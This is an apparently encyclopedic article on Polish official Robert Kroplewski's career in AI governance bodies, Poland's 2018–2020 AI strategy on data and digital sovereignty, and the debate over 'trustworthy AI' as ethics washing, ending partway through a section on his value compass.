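# Robert Kroplewski's human-centric and value-based vision of AI governance

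## Robert Kroplewski's posts and the terms he uses

Robert Kroplewski is a Polish lawyer. From March 2016 to December 2023 he was the Polish digital affairs minister's plenipotentiary for the information society, meaning the official appointed to handle that subject on the minister's behalf. In the same years he sat on several international groups that prepared the first principles for artificial intelligence (AI). From 2018 onward he spoke publicly about what AI should be for, and his themes were human dignity, trust, the economic value of data and Poland's control over its own technology.

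Kroplewski's views are worth recording mainly because of their timing. Between 2018 and 2020, the European Commission, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), the Council of Europe and UNESCO all worked on principles or rules for AI, and he took part in all four processes, according to his biographies. The extent of his influence on the results is much harder to establish.

### From media law to the ministry

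According to gov.pl's *Robert Kroplewski* (2019), the Polish government's profile of him, he has practised electronic media law since 1994 and has run his own firm since 2000. From 2004 to 2006 he directed the legal department of the National Broadcasting Council, which regulates radio and television. He then advised the telecommunications regulator, the culture ministry and a parliamentary committee, before running the legal office of Telewizja Polska, the public broadcaster, until 2016. The government profile and *Robert Kroplewski*, a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, date the television job from 2011, while Instytut Sobieskiego, the Warsaw think tank where he has been an expert since 2006, dates it from 2012. His listed specialities include privacy and the right to information, which probably helps explain why he came to AI through rights rather than engineering.

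The best evidence on his ministry job is the Supreme Audit Office (NIK) report *Zapewnienie dostępu obywateli wykluczonych cyfrowo do środków publicznych*, which examined how the ministry had dealt with the exclusion of people who lack internet access or the skills to use it. The report dates the plenipotentiary's post from 10 March 2016 and records that a new minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, dismissed the holder on 21 December 2023. Instytut Sobieskiego gives 2016–2024, but the auditors' end date is better because they worked from the ministry's files. The ministry's own list, gov.pl's *Minister's plenipotentiaries*, links the post to Kroplewski by name.

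The plenipotentiary reported directly to the minister. He was to coordinate the ministry's departments on the information society, in particular on digital exclusion and the wider use of information technology, and to help prepare government documents in the field. NIK does not list AI among his duties, though the documents could easily have covered it.

He also had to submit a report by the fifth day of every month. When the auditors asked for these reports, the ministry could not produce them or any other record of his work. The auditors blamed Janusz Cieszyński, minister for part of 2023, for failing to supervise. Cieszyński replied that nobody had told him the reports were missing. The missing records do not show that Kroplewski was idle, because the ministry had been merged into the prime minister's office in 2020 and re-created in 2023, and the two offices gave the auditors conflicting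 accounts of who held the files. Without those records, any account of his work on Polish AI policy has to rely on public statements and biographies.

Gawkowski explained the dismissal by saying he wanted specialised departments to do this work instead of plenipotentiaries. *Zarządzenie nr 35 Ministra Cyfryzacji* (2025), his order of 29 October, abolished the post and seven others.

Kroplewski held other public jobs alongside this one. Instytut Sobieskiego lists him as deputy director of an AI and data centre at NASK, a state research institute, in 2019–2020. From July 2020 he worked on a digital platform for manufacturers at the Future Industry Platform, a state foundation. The OECD's undated profile, *Robert Kroplewski*, lists him as chief executive of that project, Instytut Sobieskiego as "expert and manager", and the University of Białystok's *Biogram* (2022) as the foundation's director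 of strategy and development. These may be successive jobs or loose translations of one job title.

### The international groups

The table combines the dates from Instytut Sobieskiego, whose biography is the fullest, with those from the OECD and the Polish government.

| Body | Kroplewski's dates | Output | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), European Commission | June 2018 – July 2020 | Ethics guidelines, policy recommendations, a self-assessment list | None |
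| AIGO, expert group, OECD | November 2018 – 2019 | Groundwork for the OECD AI Principles | None; the Principles are a recommendation to governments |
| CAHAI, then CAI, Council of Europe | October 2019 or 2020 – 2024 | A convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binds states that ratify it |
| Ad hoc expert group, UNESCO | From February 2020 | Groundwork for a global recommendation on AI ethics | None |
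| Global Partnership on AI | From December 2020 | Research and joint projects | None |
| AIGO, working party, OECD | 2022–2023 | Analysis and advice on applying the Principles | None |
| Data and AI Review Board, NATO | 2022–2024 | Standards for AI and data | No general law; meant for use within NATO |

The HLEG first met on 27 June 2018, according to the European Commission (2018). Commissioner Thierry Breton told the European Parliament that the group had 50 members by the end, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies (Breton, 2022, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*). The group produced its ethics guidelines nine months after its creation, according to its coordinator, Nathalie Smuha (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). It then wrote 33 policy recommendations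 and, in 2020, a checklist developers can use to assess their own systems. The Commission was free to ignore the group's advice, but it credits the group's idea of trustworthiness with guiding its later steps towards legislation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but its preamble refers to the group's principles as non-binding.

The OECD has used the name AIGO for two bodies. The earlier one was an informal group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions and civil society. The OECD lists Kroplewski as Poland's representative. OECD slides in *AISIS outcomes* date the group's work from September 2018 to February 2019, so if he started in November, as he says, he joined after the work had begun. The group's paper, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, informed the Principles that the OECD Council adopted on 22 May 2019. Forty-two countries initially signed up to them.

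The later AIGO is the Working Party on AI Governance, an official committee made up mainly of national civil servants, which the OECD (2024) dates from early 2022. Instytut Sobieskiego lists Kroplewski as the working party's vice-chairman in 2022–2023, while the OECD's conference biography, *Robert Kroplewski*, gives his title as "co-chair". "Vice-chairman" is the safer title to use because it is the lower of the two.

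The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, had a committee called CAHAI that studied what a treaty on AI might contain. Its successor, CAI, negotiated the text. The OECD dates Kroplewski's nomination to CAHAI from October 2019, and Instytut Sobieskiego dates his membership from 2020. Both could be true if he was nominated before he started work. The OECD's biographies list the UNESCO post, but Instytut Sobieskiego's does not. Only Instytut Sobieskiego lists the NATO board post. All three posts are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from biographies, not the organisations' own membership lists.

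Kroplewski's role in the Global Partnership on AI is better documented. The partnership is an international initiative for joint research and projects on responsible AI, with 15 founding members including the EU. Poland joined on 4 December 2020, together with Brazil, the Netherlands and Spain. gov.pl's *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* names Kroplewski and Bogumił Kamiński of the Warsaw School of Economics as the two experts representing the country. The government attributed Poland's admission partly to its work in AIGO and the HLEG, where Kroplewski had sat.

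Since leaving office, he has remained an expert at Instytut Sobieskiego and has headed the Global Artificial Intelligence Alliance, which promotes "Compassion AI", the proposal that AI should express and encourage compassion. Second Renaissance's *Global Artificial Intelligence Alliance (GAIA)* lists the alliance as having four to ten people and a founding date of 2021, when Kroplewski was still a government official.

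### Five terms and one benefits office

Kroplewski shares most of his vocabulary with the groups he sat on, and the words are so abstract that they mean very little without an example. Suppose a city benefits office gets more claims than its staff can read. It buys software that scores every claim from 0 to 100 for the risk of error or fraud. The office pays low-scoring claims at once and holds high-scoring ones for investigation. A mother of two with two hourly jobs gets a score of 87 because her income varies from month to month.

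**Human-centric AI** is AI that people design and govern to serve human rights, welfare and self-determination. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), says that people who deal with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination", and that AI should add to human skills and not manipulate or herd anyone. In the benefits office, the mother would have to know that software had scored her and be able to contest the result. A caseworker would have to see the reasons for the score of 87 and be free to overrule it. The caseworker would also have to be able to use that freedom in practice, because one with four minutes per file and a manager who counts overrides will accept the score nearly every time.

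**Trustworthy AI** is the HLEG's name for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* summarises this definition. The guidelines set seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The office would need a legal basis for feeding tax records into the software. It would also have to check whether the score penalises irregular wages as such, and whether the software still works after parliament changes the benefit rules. A system can pass one of these checks and fail another, so a legal score may still be unfair to people with two jobs. Trustworthiness is also different from trust, since claimants may distrust a good system, or trust a bad one because nobody has told them how it works.

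The OECD uses both terms together. Its Recommendation, in the words of the OECD (2024), promotes a "human-centric approach to trustworthy AI".

**Human dignity** is the equal worth of every person, which no gain in efficiency may override. Unlike the two terms above, it limits the excuses an office can offer. Suppose the software speeds up payment for 20,000 families and wrongly stops payment to 200. The office might accept that result if it only weighed benefits against harms, but an official who takes dignity seriously cannot use the faster payments to justify the loss to the 200.

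Human clerks make mistakes too, and slow payment also hurts people, so dignity can't sensibly require an office without errors. A more workable reading is that everyone whose payment stops is owed reasons, a hearing before a person and something to live on in the meantime. The word "dignity" alone does not settle how to weigh one family's delay against another's wrongful refusal. Kroplewski proposed three tests for conflicts between values: dignity, well-being and protection from harm. Together, they can be called his value compass.

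**The data economy** is an economy in which collecting, sharing and analysing data is a main source of value. The OECD's conference biography lists Kroplewski as co-author of a report on the subject. Ten years of benefit claims are worth money. The software company may want to use them to improve its product, which it can then sell to other cities and perhaps back to the one that supplied the data. The term describes a state of affairs and, unlike "human-centric AI" or "trustworthy AI", sets no standard. The office still has to decide who may use the records, for what purpose, and who shares in the profit. The data economy is also in tension with privacy, since the records that most improve the scores may be the most intimate.

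**Digital sovereignty** is a state's ability to make decisions about its own data, infrastructure and technology without depending on foreign suppliers. If a company abroad stores the claims and keeps its scoring formula secret, the city cannot repair a fault or easily move to a competitor. Sovereignty would require a contract that lets the city inspect the software and take its data out, or a system that Poland runs itself, which may cost more. Neither guarantees the mother decent treatment, because sovereignty concerns who makes the decision, and what they may do to her is a matter of dignity. Polish software on Polish servers could still give her the same score of 87.

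### Whose words they are

Kroplewski's own statements come mainly from a 2019 interview, a 2020 lecture and a 2023 session in Kyoto at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations meeting. Some of the material is in Polish, and some is rough transcript. The Kyoto captions, IGF's *Town Hall #63 Impact the Future* (2023), come with a warning that they may be incomplete or inaccurate and are not an authoritative record. Digital Watch's *Impact the Future* (2023) summarizes the same session and reports his views in the third person, so it can help a reader find a topic but does not give his wording.

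It is also not always clear in what capacity he was speaking. In Kyoto he introduced himself as the person responsible for the information society, which was his government job. The programme entry, IGF's *Town Hall #63 Impact the Future* (2023), listed him as an organiser for the "Global Artificial Intelligence Association", apparently the alliance under a slightly different name.

Policy texts are weaker evidence of what he thought. The OECD's conference biography calls him "steward and co-author" of Poland's 2020 AI policy, which is good evidence that he worked on it but doesn't show which passages he wrote. His membership of the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) is even weaker evidence of his views. The group issued its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) "without prejudice to the individual position of its members on specific points", and the draft received more than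 500 public comments before the final version. The OECD's 2024 rules for its expert groups aim for full consensus but accept a "rough" one, in which a minority still disagrees. Those rules are later than the group Kroplewski joined in 2018, but they show how a document can list an expert who opposed part of it.

Translation also introduces errors. The OECD's list of AIGO participants gives his minister's title as "Minister for Digitalisation of the Information Society", which combines two people's titles, and his OECD profile lists the Future Industry foundation as "Platform Furniture Industry". Such errors are harmless in a CV, but a similar one in a sentence about autonomy or dignity could change the argument, so a single odd word in a translation or transcript should not carry much weight.

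Ministers used the same vocabulary as Kroplewski, so it is easy to attribute their words to him by mistake. In the announcement that Poland had joined the Global Partnership on AI, Marek Zagórski, then the secretary of state in charge of digital affairs, spoke of "ensuring the protection of human dignity" in a global race. Kroplewski's name appears a few paragraphs above that line, which sounds like him.

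## Poland's first AI strategy, 2018–2020: data and digital sovereignty

The Polish government took just over two years to produce its first AI strategy, from expert recommendations in November 2018 to a cabinet resolution in December 2020. Kroplewski helped run the work from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji). The documents treat data as a source of national wealth and warn against depending on others for AI.

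### Kroplewski's part in the documents

More than a hundred outside experts worked unpaid on Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Założenia do strategii AI w Polsce* (2018), the "assumptions" for a later strategy. They were split into four groups, on the data economy, finance, education, and ethics and law. The credits list Kroplewski as head of the ministry's AI team and as one of its experts on finance and on ethics and law. Three other officials covered the data economy. Roman Szewczyk of the research institute PIAP wrote the chapter on that subject, drawing on a survey of his group, so the 2018 case for sharing data is more his than Kroplewski's.

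Kroplewski had a larger part in the next version, *Polityka Rozwoju Sztucznej Inteligencji w Polsce na lata 2019* (Ciesielski, Flakiewicz and colleagues, 2019), a full policy drafted for public consultation in August 2019. Four ministers had set up the drafting team of twelve, which Kroplewski headed jointly with Jan Filip Staniłko, the innovation director at the ministry of entrepreneurship and technology. This is the best documentary link between Kroplewski and the strategy, because he shared responsibility for the whole text.

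The Council of Ministers adopted the final version, *Policy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Poland from 2020* (2020), on 28 December 2020. The policy does not name Kroplewski, but the OECD's description of him as a co-author is plausible, since the mission statement at the end closely follows the one in the draft he had headed.

### Why data counts as an input to production

Ciesielski and colleagues describe data as a factor of production alongside capital and labour, meaning an input that a business needs to make its product. To build translation software, for example, a company needs programmers, computers and many sentences that people have already translated. Szewczyk's group suggested that public bodies could supply such sentences from their stock of translated European Commission documents.

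Unlike the other inputs, data is what economists call non-rival. Only one farmer can drive a tractor at a time, but any number of companies can use the same file of sentences at once, and the original holder keeps it. If a file could help fifty companies but only one may open it, the economy loses whatever the other forty-nine would have made.

The Council of Ministers warned that low wages, long an advantage for Polish industry, would stop mattering once a factory of 500 people could run with five operators. The 2018 finance group, under Tomasz Huś of the insurer PZU's innovation lab, expected AI to add 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points to annual economic growth and to create 1.3 million jobs for every million it destroyed. But the losses would fall on countries that use AI, while the gains would go to those that build it.

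Huś's group therefore wanted Poland among the top 20–25% of AI-building countries. This would require about 720 companies and 8.3 billion zloty in yearly revenue by 2025, at least a 24-fold increase. The group worked back to these figures from the rank it wanted, so they are weak evidence of what Polish companies could realistically achieve.

Szewczyk's group expected the data economy to grow in Poland whatever the state did, but it also worried that Polish companies might end up as contractors for foreign ones, which would keep most of the profit.

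### What keeps data locked up

Some of the obstacles are commercial. Large digital companies collect huge datasets and build closed systems around them, while most Polish technology companies are small and have little data. There are also practical obstacles, such as the long time a doctor may spend labelling medical images before software can learn from them. The 2018 experts also found no settled rules for buying and selling data fairly, and described the problem as difficult and not fully documented.

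Silesian Catalyst, a Polish chemicals company, uses image analysis to measure the properties of a plastic during production. According to Marczuk, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2019), in *Iloraz sztucznej inteligencji*, the software has to learn from the past records of each client's own plant, and a shortage of such records rules out the methods that need the most data. Combining records from several plants might ease the shortage, but no plant has an obvious reason to share its records with a rival.

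Ciesielski and colleagues proposed several remedies:

- Nobody should own raw machine data, just as nobody owns a mathematical equation. Trade secrets would keep their protection.
- The state should push large companies to make their systems work with those of smaller ones.
- Companies should be able to pool raw data voluntarily in secure "virtual repositories".
- Companies that take public money to introduce AI should have to put data into public stores.

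The last two fit together awkwardly, because a company that needs the grant is not really acting voluntarily. The wording on ownership is also loose. In one place the common-good principle covers only non-personal data, but in another the rule that raw data should be "free" applies absolutely to data from human activity. The second passage is part of an argument against property rights in data, so "free" probably means that nobody owns the data, not that anyone may read it. The final policy separated the two cases, listing "ownership and transferability" of personal data and "lack of ownership" of industrial data among its legal aims.

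### An example: hospitals pooling scans

The 2018 experts and the 2019 drafters both recommended a central repository of anonymised medical records, including images. If 25 hospitals each have 40 scans of a rare tumour, one hospital's scans are probably too few to train reliable software, but the combined thousand might be enough. Each hospital keeps its own scans when it shares them, so the potential gain is large and the direct effort is mostly in preparing the files.

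The hospitals would first remove names and identity numbers, convert the scans to a common format and label the tumours. Szewczyk's group suggested software that proposes labels for doctors to accept or correct, which would save them much of their time. The repository would then store the copies. Access could be fully or partly open, depending on what the groups involved wanted and on the interests of the state.

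A data trust adds a steward who controls access on behalf of those who supplied the data. A company might apply to use the scans for one stated purpose, train its software on the steward's computers and take away the trained software but not the scans. The 2020 policy uses "data trust" and "virtual data repository" almost interchangeably and does not specify the steward's duties, although most of the protection depends on them.

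Protecting patients' privacy remains the main difficulty. A rare diagnosis, an age and a small town may be enough to identify a patient without a name, and trained software can sometimes reveal details of the examples it learned from. Removing more detail lowers these risks but makes the scans less useful. The policy would allow research on medical data "with or without" techniques such as anonymisation if the patient explicitly consents. This probably means that researchers would need consent whenever they want identifiable records.

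The timetable was also odd, because the Council of Ministers planned to pilot the storage of anonymised medical data by 2023 but gave itself until 2027 to update the law on access to sensitive data. Hospitals would have had to run the pilots under the old rules, and cautious lawyers might well have advised them to wait.

### Six areas, two deadlines and the place of dignity

The policy has six areas, each with goals for 2023, for 2027 and for the longer term. The table gives examples.

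| Area | By 2023 | By 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Retraining plans for people in threatened jobs | Legal conditions for sharing sensitive data |
| Innovative companies | More public orders for AI; incentives to share data | More AI companies, including on the Warsaw Stock Exchange |
| Science | Projects on processing the Polish language | Closer ties between universities and business |
| Education | Practical AI lessons at every stage | A full AI curriculum in schools |
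| International cooperation | Data trusts with foreign partners | Joint projects with neighbours and allies |
| Public sector | Checks on officials' algorithms; medical data pilots | Direct access to all open public data; an AI ethics code |

The policy's overarching aim pairs the protection of dignity with "conditions for fair competition". Under its plans for diplomacy, Polish representatives are to raise dignity in international bodies. The ethics code is to draw on Article 30 of the Polish constitution, which concerns human dignity.

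The public-sector chapter contains the more practical protections. Before using an algorithm, an office would have to assess its likely errors and biases and decide who is responsible for it. The government would also develop a standard way to explain decisions made with AI and a way to appeal them. These protections would matter more to the mother whose benefit claim scored 87 than any general statement about dignity. But they were only plans, and the policy set no deadline for answering her appeal.

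Funding was another weak point. Huś's group had estimated that Poland needed to invest about 9.5 billion zloty in commercial AI by 2023, with EU programmes covering at most a fifth. Most of the policy's funding table consists of general support for innovation, and the three national programmes devoted mainly to AI and machine learning total 968 million zloty. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the 9.5 billion was to include private investment and the 968 million includes training.

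The policy made the digital affairs minister responsible for coordination. Each ministry was to submit a yearly plan with costs, and a task force under the prime minister's plenipotentiary for GovTech, a programme for buying innovative technology, was to review the plans. The policy did not state a role for Kroplewski's post, but it listed the Future Industry Platform, where he also worked, as a source of 20 million zloty in support for companies.

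The policy's own effect is hard to judge. GovTech started in 2018, and Poland joined the Global Partnership on AI 24 days before the cabinet adopted the policy, so neither can count as a result of it. Some of the long-term goals can be checked, such as a top-ten place in the AI Readiness Index, a ranking of governments, or one globally recognised Polish AI company, but others, such as a "culture of lifelong learning", are too vague to measure.

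### What sovereignty meant

The 2019 draft contains the clearest account of sovereignty. Ciesielski and colleagues argued that Poland had to invest in AI to remain able to set the terms of its own development. Otherwise, they warned, it would become deeply dependent on outside suppliers, and AI might shift locally created wealth to whichever countries or companies controlled the technology best. They proposed training creative and scientific staff, managing access to data from Polish society and business in a new way, and increasing intellectual property's share of the economy.

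Digital sovereignty also covered computing and standards. The 2018 experts wanted a Polish AI Platform that would open existing computing centres to Polish companies. The 2020 policy added the goals of a trusted public cloud for citizens' data and a stronger Polish voice in international rule-making. Kroplewski was already pursuing the second goal through his committee work.

The drafting teams wrote these passages, but one of Kroplewski's own slides comes close to the subject. In *Autonomia kontra automatyzacja*, the slides for a lecture on AI ethics, Kroplewski (2020) summed up Europe with words including "freedom" and Russia with words including "dependence". He was comparing civilisations, so the slide is weak evidence of what he thought about cloud contracts.

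Marek Zagórski, the minister at the time, defined sovereignty more loosely, which made the idea easier to support but harder to test. IGF Poland's *Polish Internet Governance Forum Summary Report* (2019) covers a conference on "Technological Sovereignty" that he opened in December 2018, a month after the expert recommendations came out. He wanted the term to include rights on the internet, data as a currency, and regulation that might protect people or restrict them.

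By 2020 the word "sovereignty" had almost disappeared. The adopted policy refers once to Poland taking part in an industrial revolution as "a sovereign state", and once to the individual's "sovereignty over AI", which is closer to personal autonomy than to state power. Many of the practical aims still remained, including the cloud, the training programmes and the wish to stop being merely a consumer of others' inventions.

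### Open data, foreign clouds and the critics

Open data and sovereignty can conflict. Suppose the 25 hospitals publish their thousand scans for anyone to use. A start-up in Łódź and a large foreign company both download them, and the foreign company finishes a better product first because it has far more computing power. Polish patients get better diagnoses, but Polish hospitals pay a foreign supplier for software trained on their own scans.

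Closing the repository to foreigners could also lead other countries to close theirs, and Polish doctors need foreign scans for rare tumours. According to IGF Poland, a panel at the 2018 conference supported opening data but thought "symmetry" with foreign countries and large companies was equally important. The 2020 policy similarly proposed data trusts open to any European organisation on equal and reciprocal terms. That makes sense for scans, although it protects Europe's position more than Poland's.

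Cloud computing raises a different problem, because a Polish company can own its software and still depend on foreign infrastructure. For example, all the Polish companies featured by Marczuk and colleagues used Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft paid for the report and the companies were its partners, so we can't infer from them how common such dependence was.

The report's introduction presents that combination as a success, because the companies create intellectual property in Poland, sell to clients worldwide and support better-paid jobs at home. This is a serious objection to the sovereignty aim. If a foreign cloud is cheaper and better, a small company that avoids it may lose customers. But a supplier can later raise prices, change its terms or withdraw a service, and by then moving may be expensive. Being able to leave a foreign cloud therefore seems a better aim than never using one.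 The policy's plan for a trusted public cloud leaves the question open, because it does not specify who may own or supply the equipment.

Skills do not guarantee control either. The Council of Ministers listed OpenAI, the programming library PyTorch and the game-playing system AlphaStar among the achievements that Poles had created or helped create. All three came from American companies or their subsidiaries. Poland had educated some of the people behind them, but the products and most of the profits were outside the country.

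Another objection is that Poland is too small. At the 2018 conference, Katarzyna Szymielewicz of the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, doubted that national ideas could ever shape a global framework. She was discussing the liability of online platforms, but the point applies to AI standards too. A panel on the economy was much more confident and thought Poles could reproduce any advanced AI solution within 12 months, though that estimate didn't cover the hardware needed to run the algorithms.

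The government partly accepted the objection about size. The 2020 policy states that no country can achieve significant AI development alone, and it calls for partnerships in the EU, NATO and beyond. Sovereignty here means having enough skill, data and computing power to be a useful partner and to refuse a bad deal. This goal is more realistic than self-sufficiency, but failure is harder to identify because a government can describe almost any degree of dependence as cooperation.

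### The policy to 2030

The 2020 policy outlasted Kroplewski's post. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2026), an impact assessment dated 15 April 2026, still described it as part of the current legal system and its replacement as a draft. The cabinet would have to repeal the 2020 resolution to bring in the new policy (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, 2026). The ministry justified the change on the grounds that technology, regulation and strategy had all changed, and that without a coherent plan Poland could lose ground to countries investing heavily in AI.

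The competitive argument is therefore much the same as in 2018. The November draft of Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 roku* (2025) also keeps an active role for the state, which is to set directions, stimulate the market and support innovators. It again relies on cooperation between science, business and the public sector.

The IT industry's chamber, PIIT, had commented on the plans in June 2025. It wanted to judge the policy by whether Poland became more present and competitive in European and global AI, and to treat the EU's "AI Continent" plan as a means to that end (PIIT, 2025). It also complained that promises of consistency with other government strategies did not lead to concrete programmes. The later November draft may have dealt with some of this, but the same weakness was present in the 2020 policy, which listed many tools but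 gave few of them budgets.

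## Trust and human autonomy in a 2019 interview and a 2020 lecture

On 16 August 2019 the Polish website Sztuczna Inteligencja published an interview with Kroplewski titled "Trust can be sold". The draft AI policy whose drafting he jointly headed followed four days later, and Ciesielski and colleagues subtitled it "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence: autonomy and competition". In 2020 he gave a lecture on AI ethics called "Autonomy versus automation". The interview gives a commercial reason for ethical AI, while the lecture is more about people's control over their own lives, which would matter even if it made no money.

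### Ethical AI as a European product

According to the website's summary of the interview, ethical AI is to be a product made in Europe, such as a smart vacuum cleaner or fridge that people can trust. An "appropriate test" would verify that the design, implementation and use of the AI had followed the rules. This wording may be the editors' rather than Kroplewski's, and it doesn't specify who would run the test or what would happen to a product that failed.

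The economic idea is sound. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner uses a camera to map a flat. A buyer can compare prices and suction in the shop, but can't see whether the device sends the map elsewhere. A company that spends money to keep the map on the device has higher costs but no advantage that buyers can see, so a careless competitor can undercut it. Like crash tests for cars, a credible test would let buyers tell the two apart, and the careful company could charge more for the protection.

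A product's use is harder to test than its design. An inspector can check before the sale whether the machine needs a camera at all and whether its factory settings are safe. But a software update a year after the inspection might start sending the maps to an advertiser.

*EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019) reports that in April 2019 Andrus Ansip, a vice-president of the European Commission, said ethical AI could become "a competitive advantage for Europe". AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019) presented the EU's guidelines as an attempt to extend Europe's reputation for safe, high-quality products to AI. Kroplewski therefore did not invent the idea, and the interview is better evidence that he shared the Commission's view than that he shaped it.

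"Made in Europe" is the weak part, because a test applies to the product and a foreign company can pass it too. Polish Radio's *AI-powered home appliances gain ground in Poland* (2025) described smart fridges and vacuum cleaners, including a range from Samsung, which is South Korean. Producers were advertising lower energy use and machines that adapt to their owners' habits. This is only one article, but it suggests that a good test might protect Polish buyers without doing much for European manufacturers.

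### The objection that trustworthy AI is marketing

Four months before the interview, Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat with Kroplewski on the HLEG, had called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. He was responding to the group's own guidelines in an op-ed, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He argued that a dishonest company with reliable AI would just behave badly more effectively. In his view, the phrase "trustworthy AI" was about developing future markets, and the ethics debates were decoration for an investment strategy.

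Metzinger is right about the word, but this matters less than it seems because someone who trusts a fridge is relying on the people who made it and run its software, and a test can examine what those people do. The vocabulary is still vague. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, observed that people apparently agree AI should be trustworthy but are less clear about what that involves. Dishonest companies are a more serious problem, and the best answer is to test how companies use their products as well as how they design them.

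Metzinger's political charge was "ethics washing". Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides for a European Parliament event, defined this as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. His evidence came from inside the group. As Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines*, he and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the task of defining "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They proposed several:

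- research on autonomous weapons
- the scoring of citizens
- automated identification of people by their faces
- AI systems that operate in disguise.

Industry members pressed the group to delete the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. Companies and their lobby associations held 26 of the 52 seats, while experts in ethics held four. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger with passages that the group did not adopt, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019). This account comes mostly from the losing side, since the industry lobbyist they blame declined to comment. None of it shows which side Kroplewski took.

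The best reply to Metzinger is that binding law followed. In 2021 the European Commission proposed rules for AI, and its executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager called trust a necessity rather than an extra. The AI Act of 2024 bans some kinds of social scoring and limits police use of live facial recognition, so parts of two deleted red lines became law, but the one on autonomous weapons did not. In the interview *Geist aus der Flasche* (Forschung & Lehre, 2021), Metzinger complained that the Commission's bill had dealt with these weapons in one sentence.

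The ethics debate therefore did not replace regulation in Europe but may have delayed it. According to Klöver and Fanta, discussion of laws stopped in November 2018 because of fears that the guidelines would be late.

By 2021 Metzinger's position was closer to Kroplewski's than his op-ed suggests. He told Forschung & Lehre that Europe's basic idea was "goldrichtig", or absolutely right, because if people could not trust American and Chinese technology, ethical technology might be Europe's selling point. He complained that large European companies did not mean it and wanted only voluntary commitments. He and Kroplewski thus agreed that trustworthiness could be a selling point, but this leaves open who would verify it.

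This is the weakest part of Kroplewski's case. The most likely candidate for his "appropriate test" is the HLEG's checklist, which was in its trial phase that summer. The European Commission describes the checklist as a tool for self-assessment, and a sceptical buyer has little reason to pay more for a product because its manufacturer has assessed it.

It is also unclear how much trust helps sell AI. EIT's *Building Trustworthy AI*, a promotional article from an EU innovation body, presents trust as Europe's competitive advantage. But DFKI's *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis* argues that Europe also needs large-scale capital, coherent rules and its own computing infrastructure, and that it still has to promote trust as an advantage. In the subtitle of *Vertrauenswürdige KI Made in Germany und Europe* (2022), Krokowski and Hirsch-Kreinsen asked whether trustworthy AI was a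 distinguishing feature or a sales trick. It could be either, depending on whether the AI is tested independently.

### Competing standards and Koneczny's civilisations

In the 2020 lecture, Kroplewski took the commercial idea further. Next to a world map adapted from an Australian white paper on AI ethics, he described ethical frameworks as competing technical and organisational standards. For example, Europe might require every care robot to keep a record of its decisions. A company that sells robots worldwide may find one production line cheaper than two and build record-keeping into all its robots. The practice would then spread to countries that never adopted the European rule, and European companies would have a head start in meeting it.

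Competition can also lower standards. Metzinger quoted an EU advisory group's warning about "ethics shopping", in which companies move the development and use of AI to regions with lower ethical standards. Either way, a standard may prevail simply because it has the backing of the biggest market.

Kroplewski attributed differences between ethical systems to differences between civilisations. He borrowed the quincunx, a set of five values, from the Polish historian Feliks Koneczny (1862–1949). The values are good, truth, health, prosperity and beauty. On this view, a civilisation's attitude to them defines both the civilisation and its ethics.

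He then described each part of the world in a few words. He associated Europe with humanism, individualism, freedom and diversity, and China with the efficiency of a single ruling power. He associated North America with utilitarianism, and Africa with exclusion, tribal ties and assimilation. He described corporations separately, as providers of "services and not values".

Koneczny is a contested source. He taught that civilisations are separate ways of organising collective life and that no mixture of them can last. Critics object that real cultures constantly borrow from each other and contain deep disagreements. They have also found antisemitism in his writing about a "Jewish civilisation".

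Kroplewski's list has further problems that do not come from Koneczny, who did not sort civilisations by continent. It lists India and China separately from Asia, although both are part of it. It describes more than a billion Africans in a single phrase and gives Europe most of the flattering words. It is also hard to think of an observation that would disprove any of the labels.

Three slides later in the same lecture, Kroplewski cited better evidence from Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, on which ethical principles take priority in strategy documents and social research. Counting what governments and companies have written is a much more reliable way to compare their ethics than describing a continent in three words.

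His conclusion about human autonomy does not depend on the typology. A woman who cannot contest a computer's refusal of her loan has the same complaint in Nairobi as in Kraków. The claim that ethical frameworks compete depends only on trade and differing laws. A group of experts advising the European Commission could not agree on whether anything was non-negotiable, which would be odd if Europe had one shared ethic.

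### The value compass in a care home

Kroplewski called his three tests (dignity, well-being and protection from harm) a "compass for compromises in conflicts of values" and credited them to the draft by UNESCO's expert group. The opening paragraph of that draft, *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (7 September 2020), refers to "human dignity, well-being and the prevention of harm as a compass".

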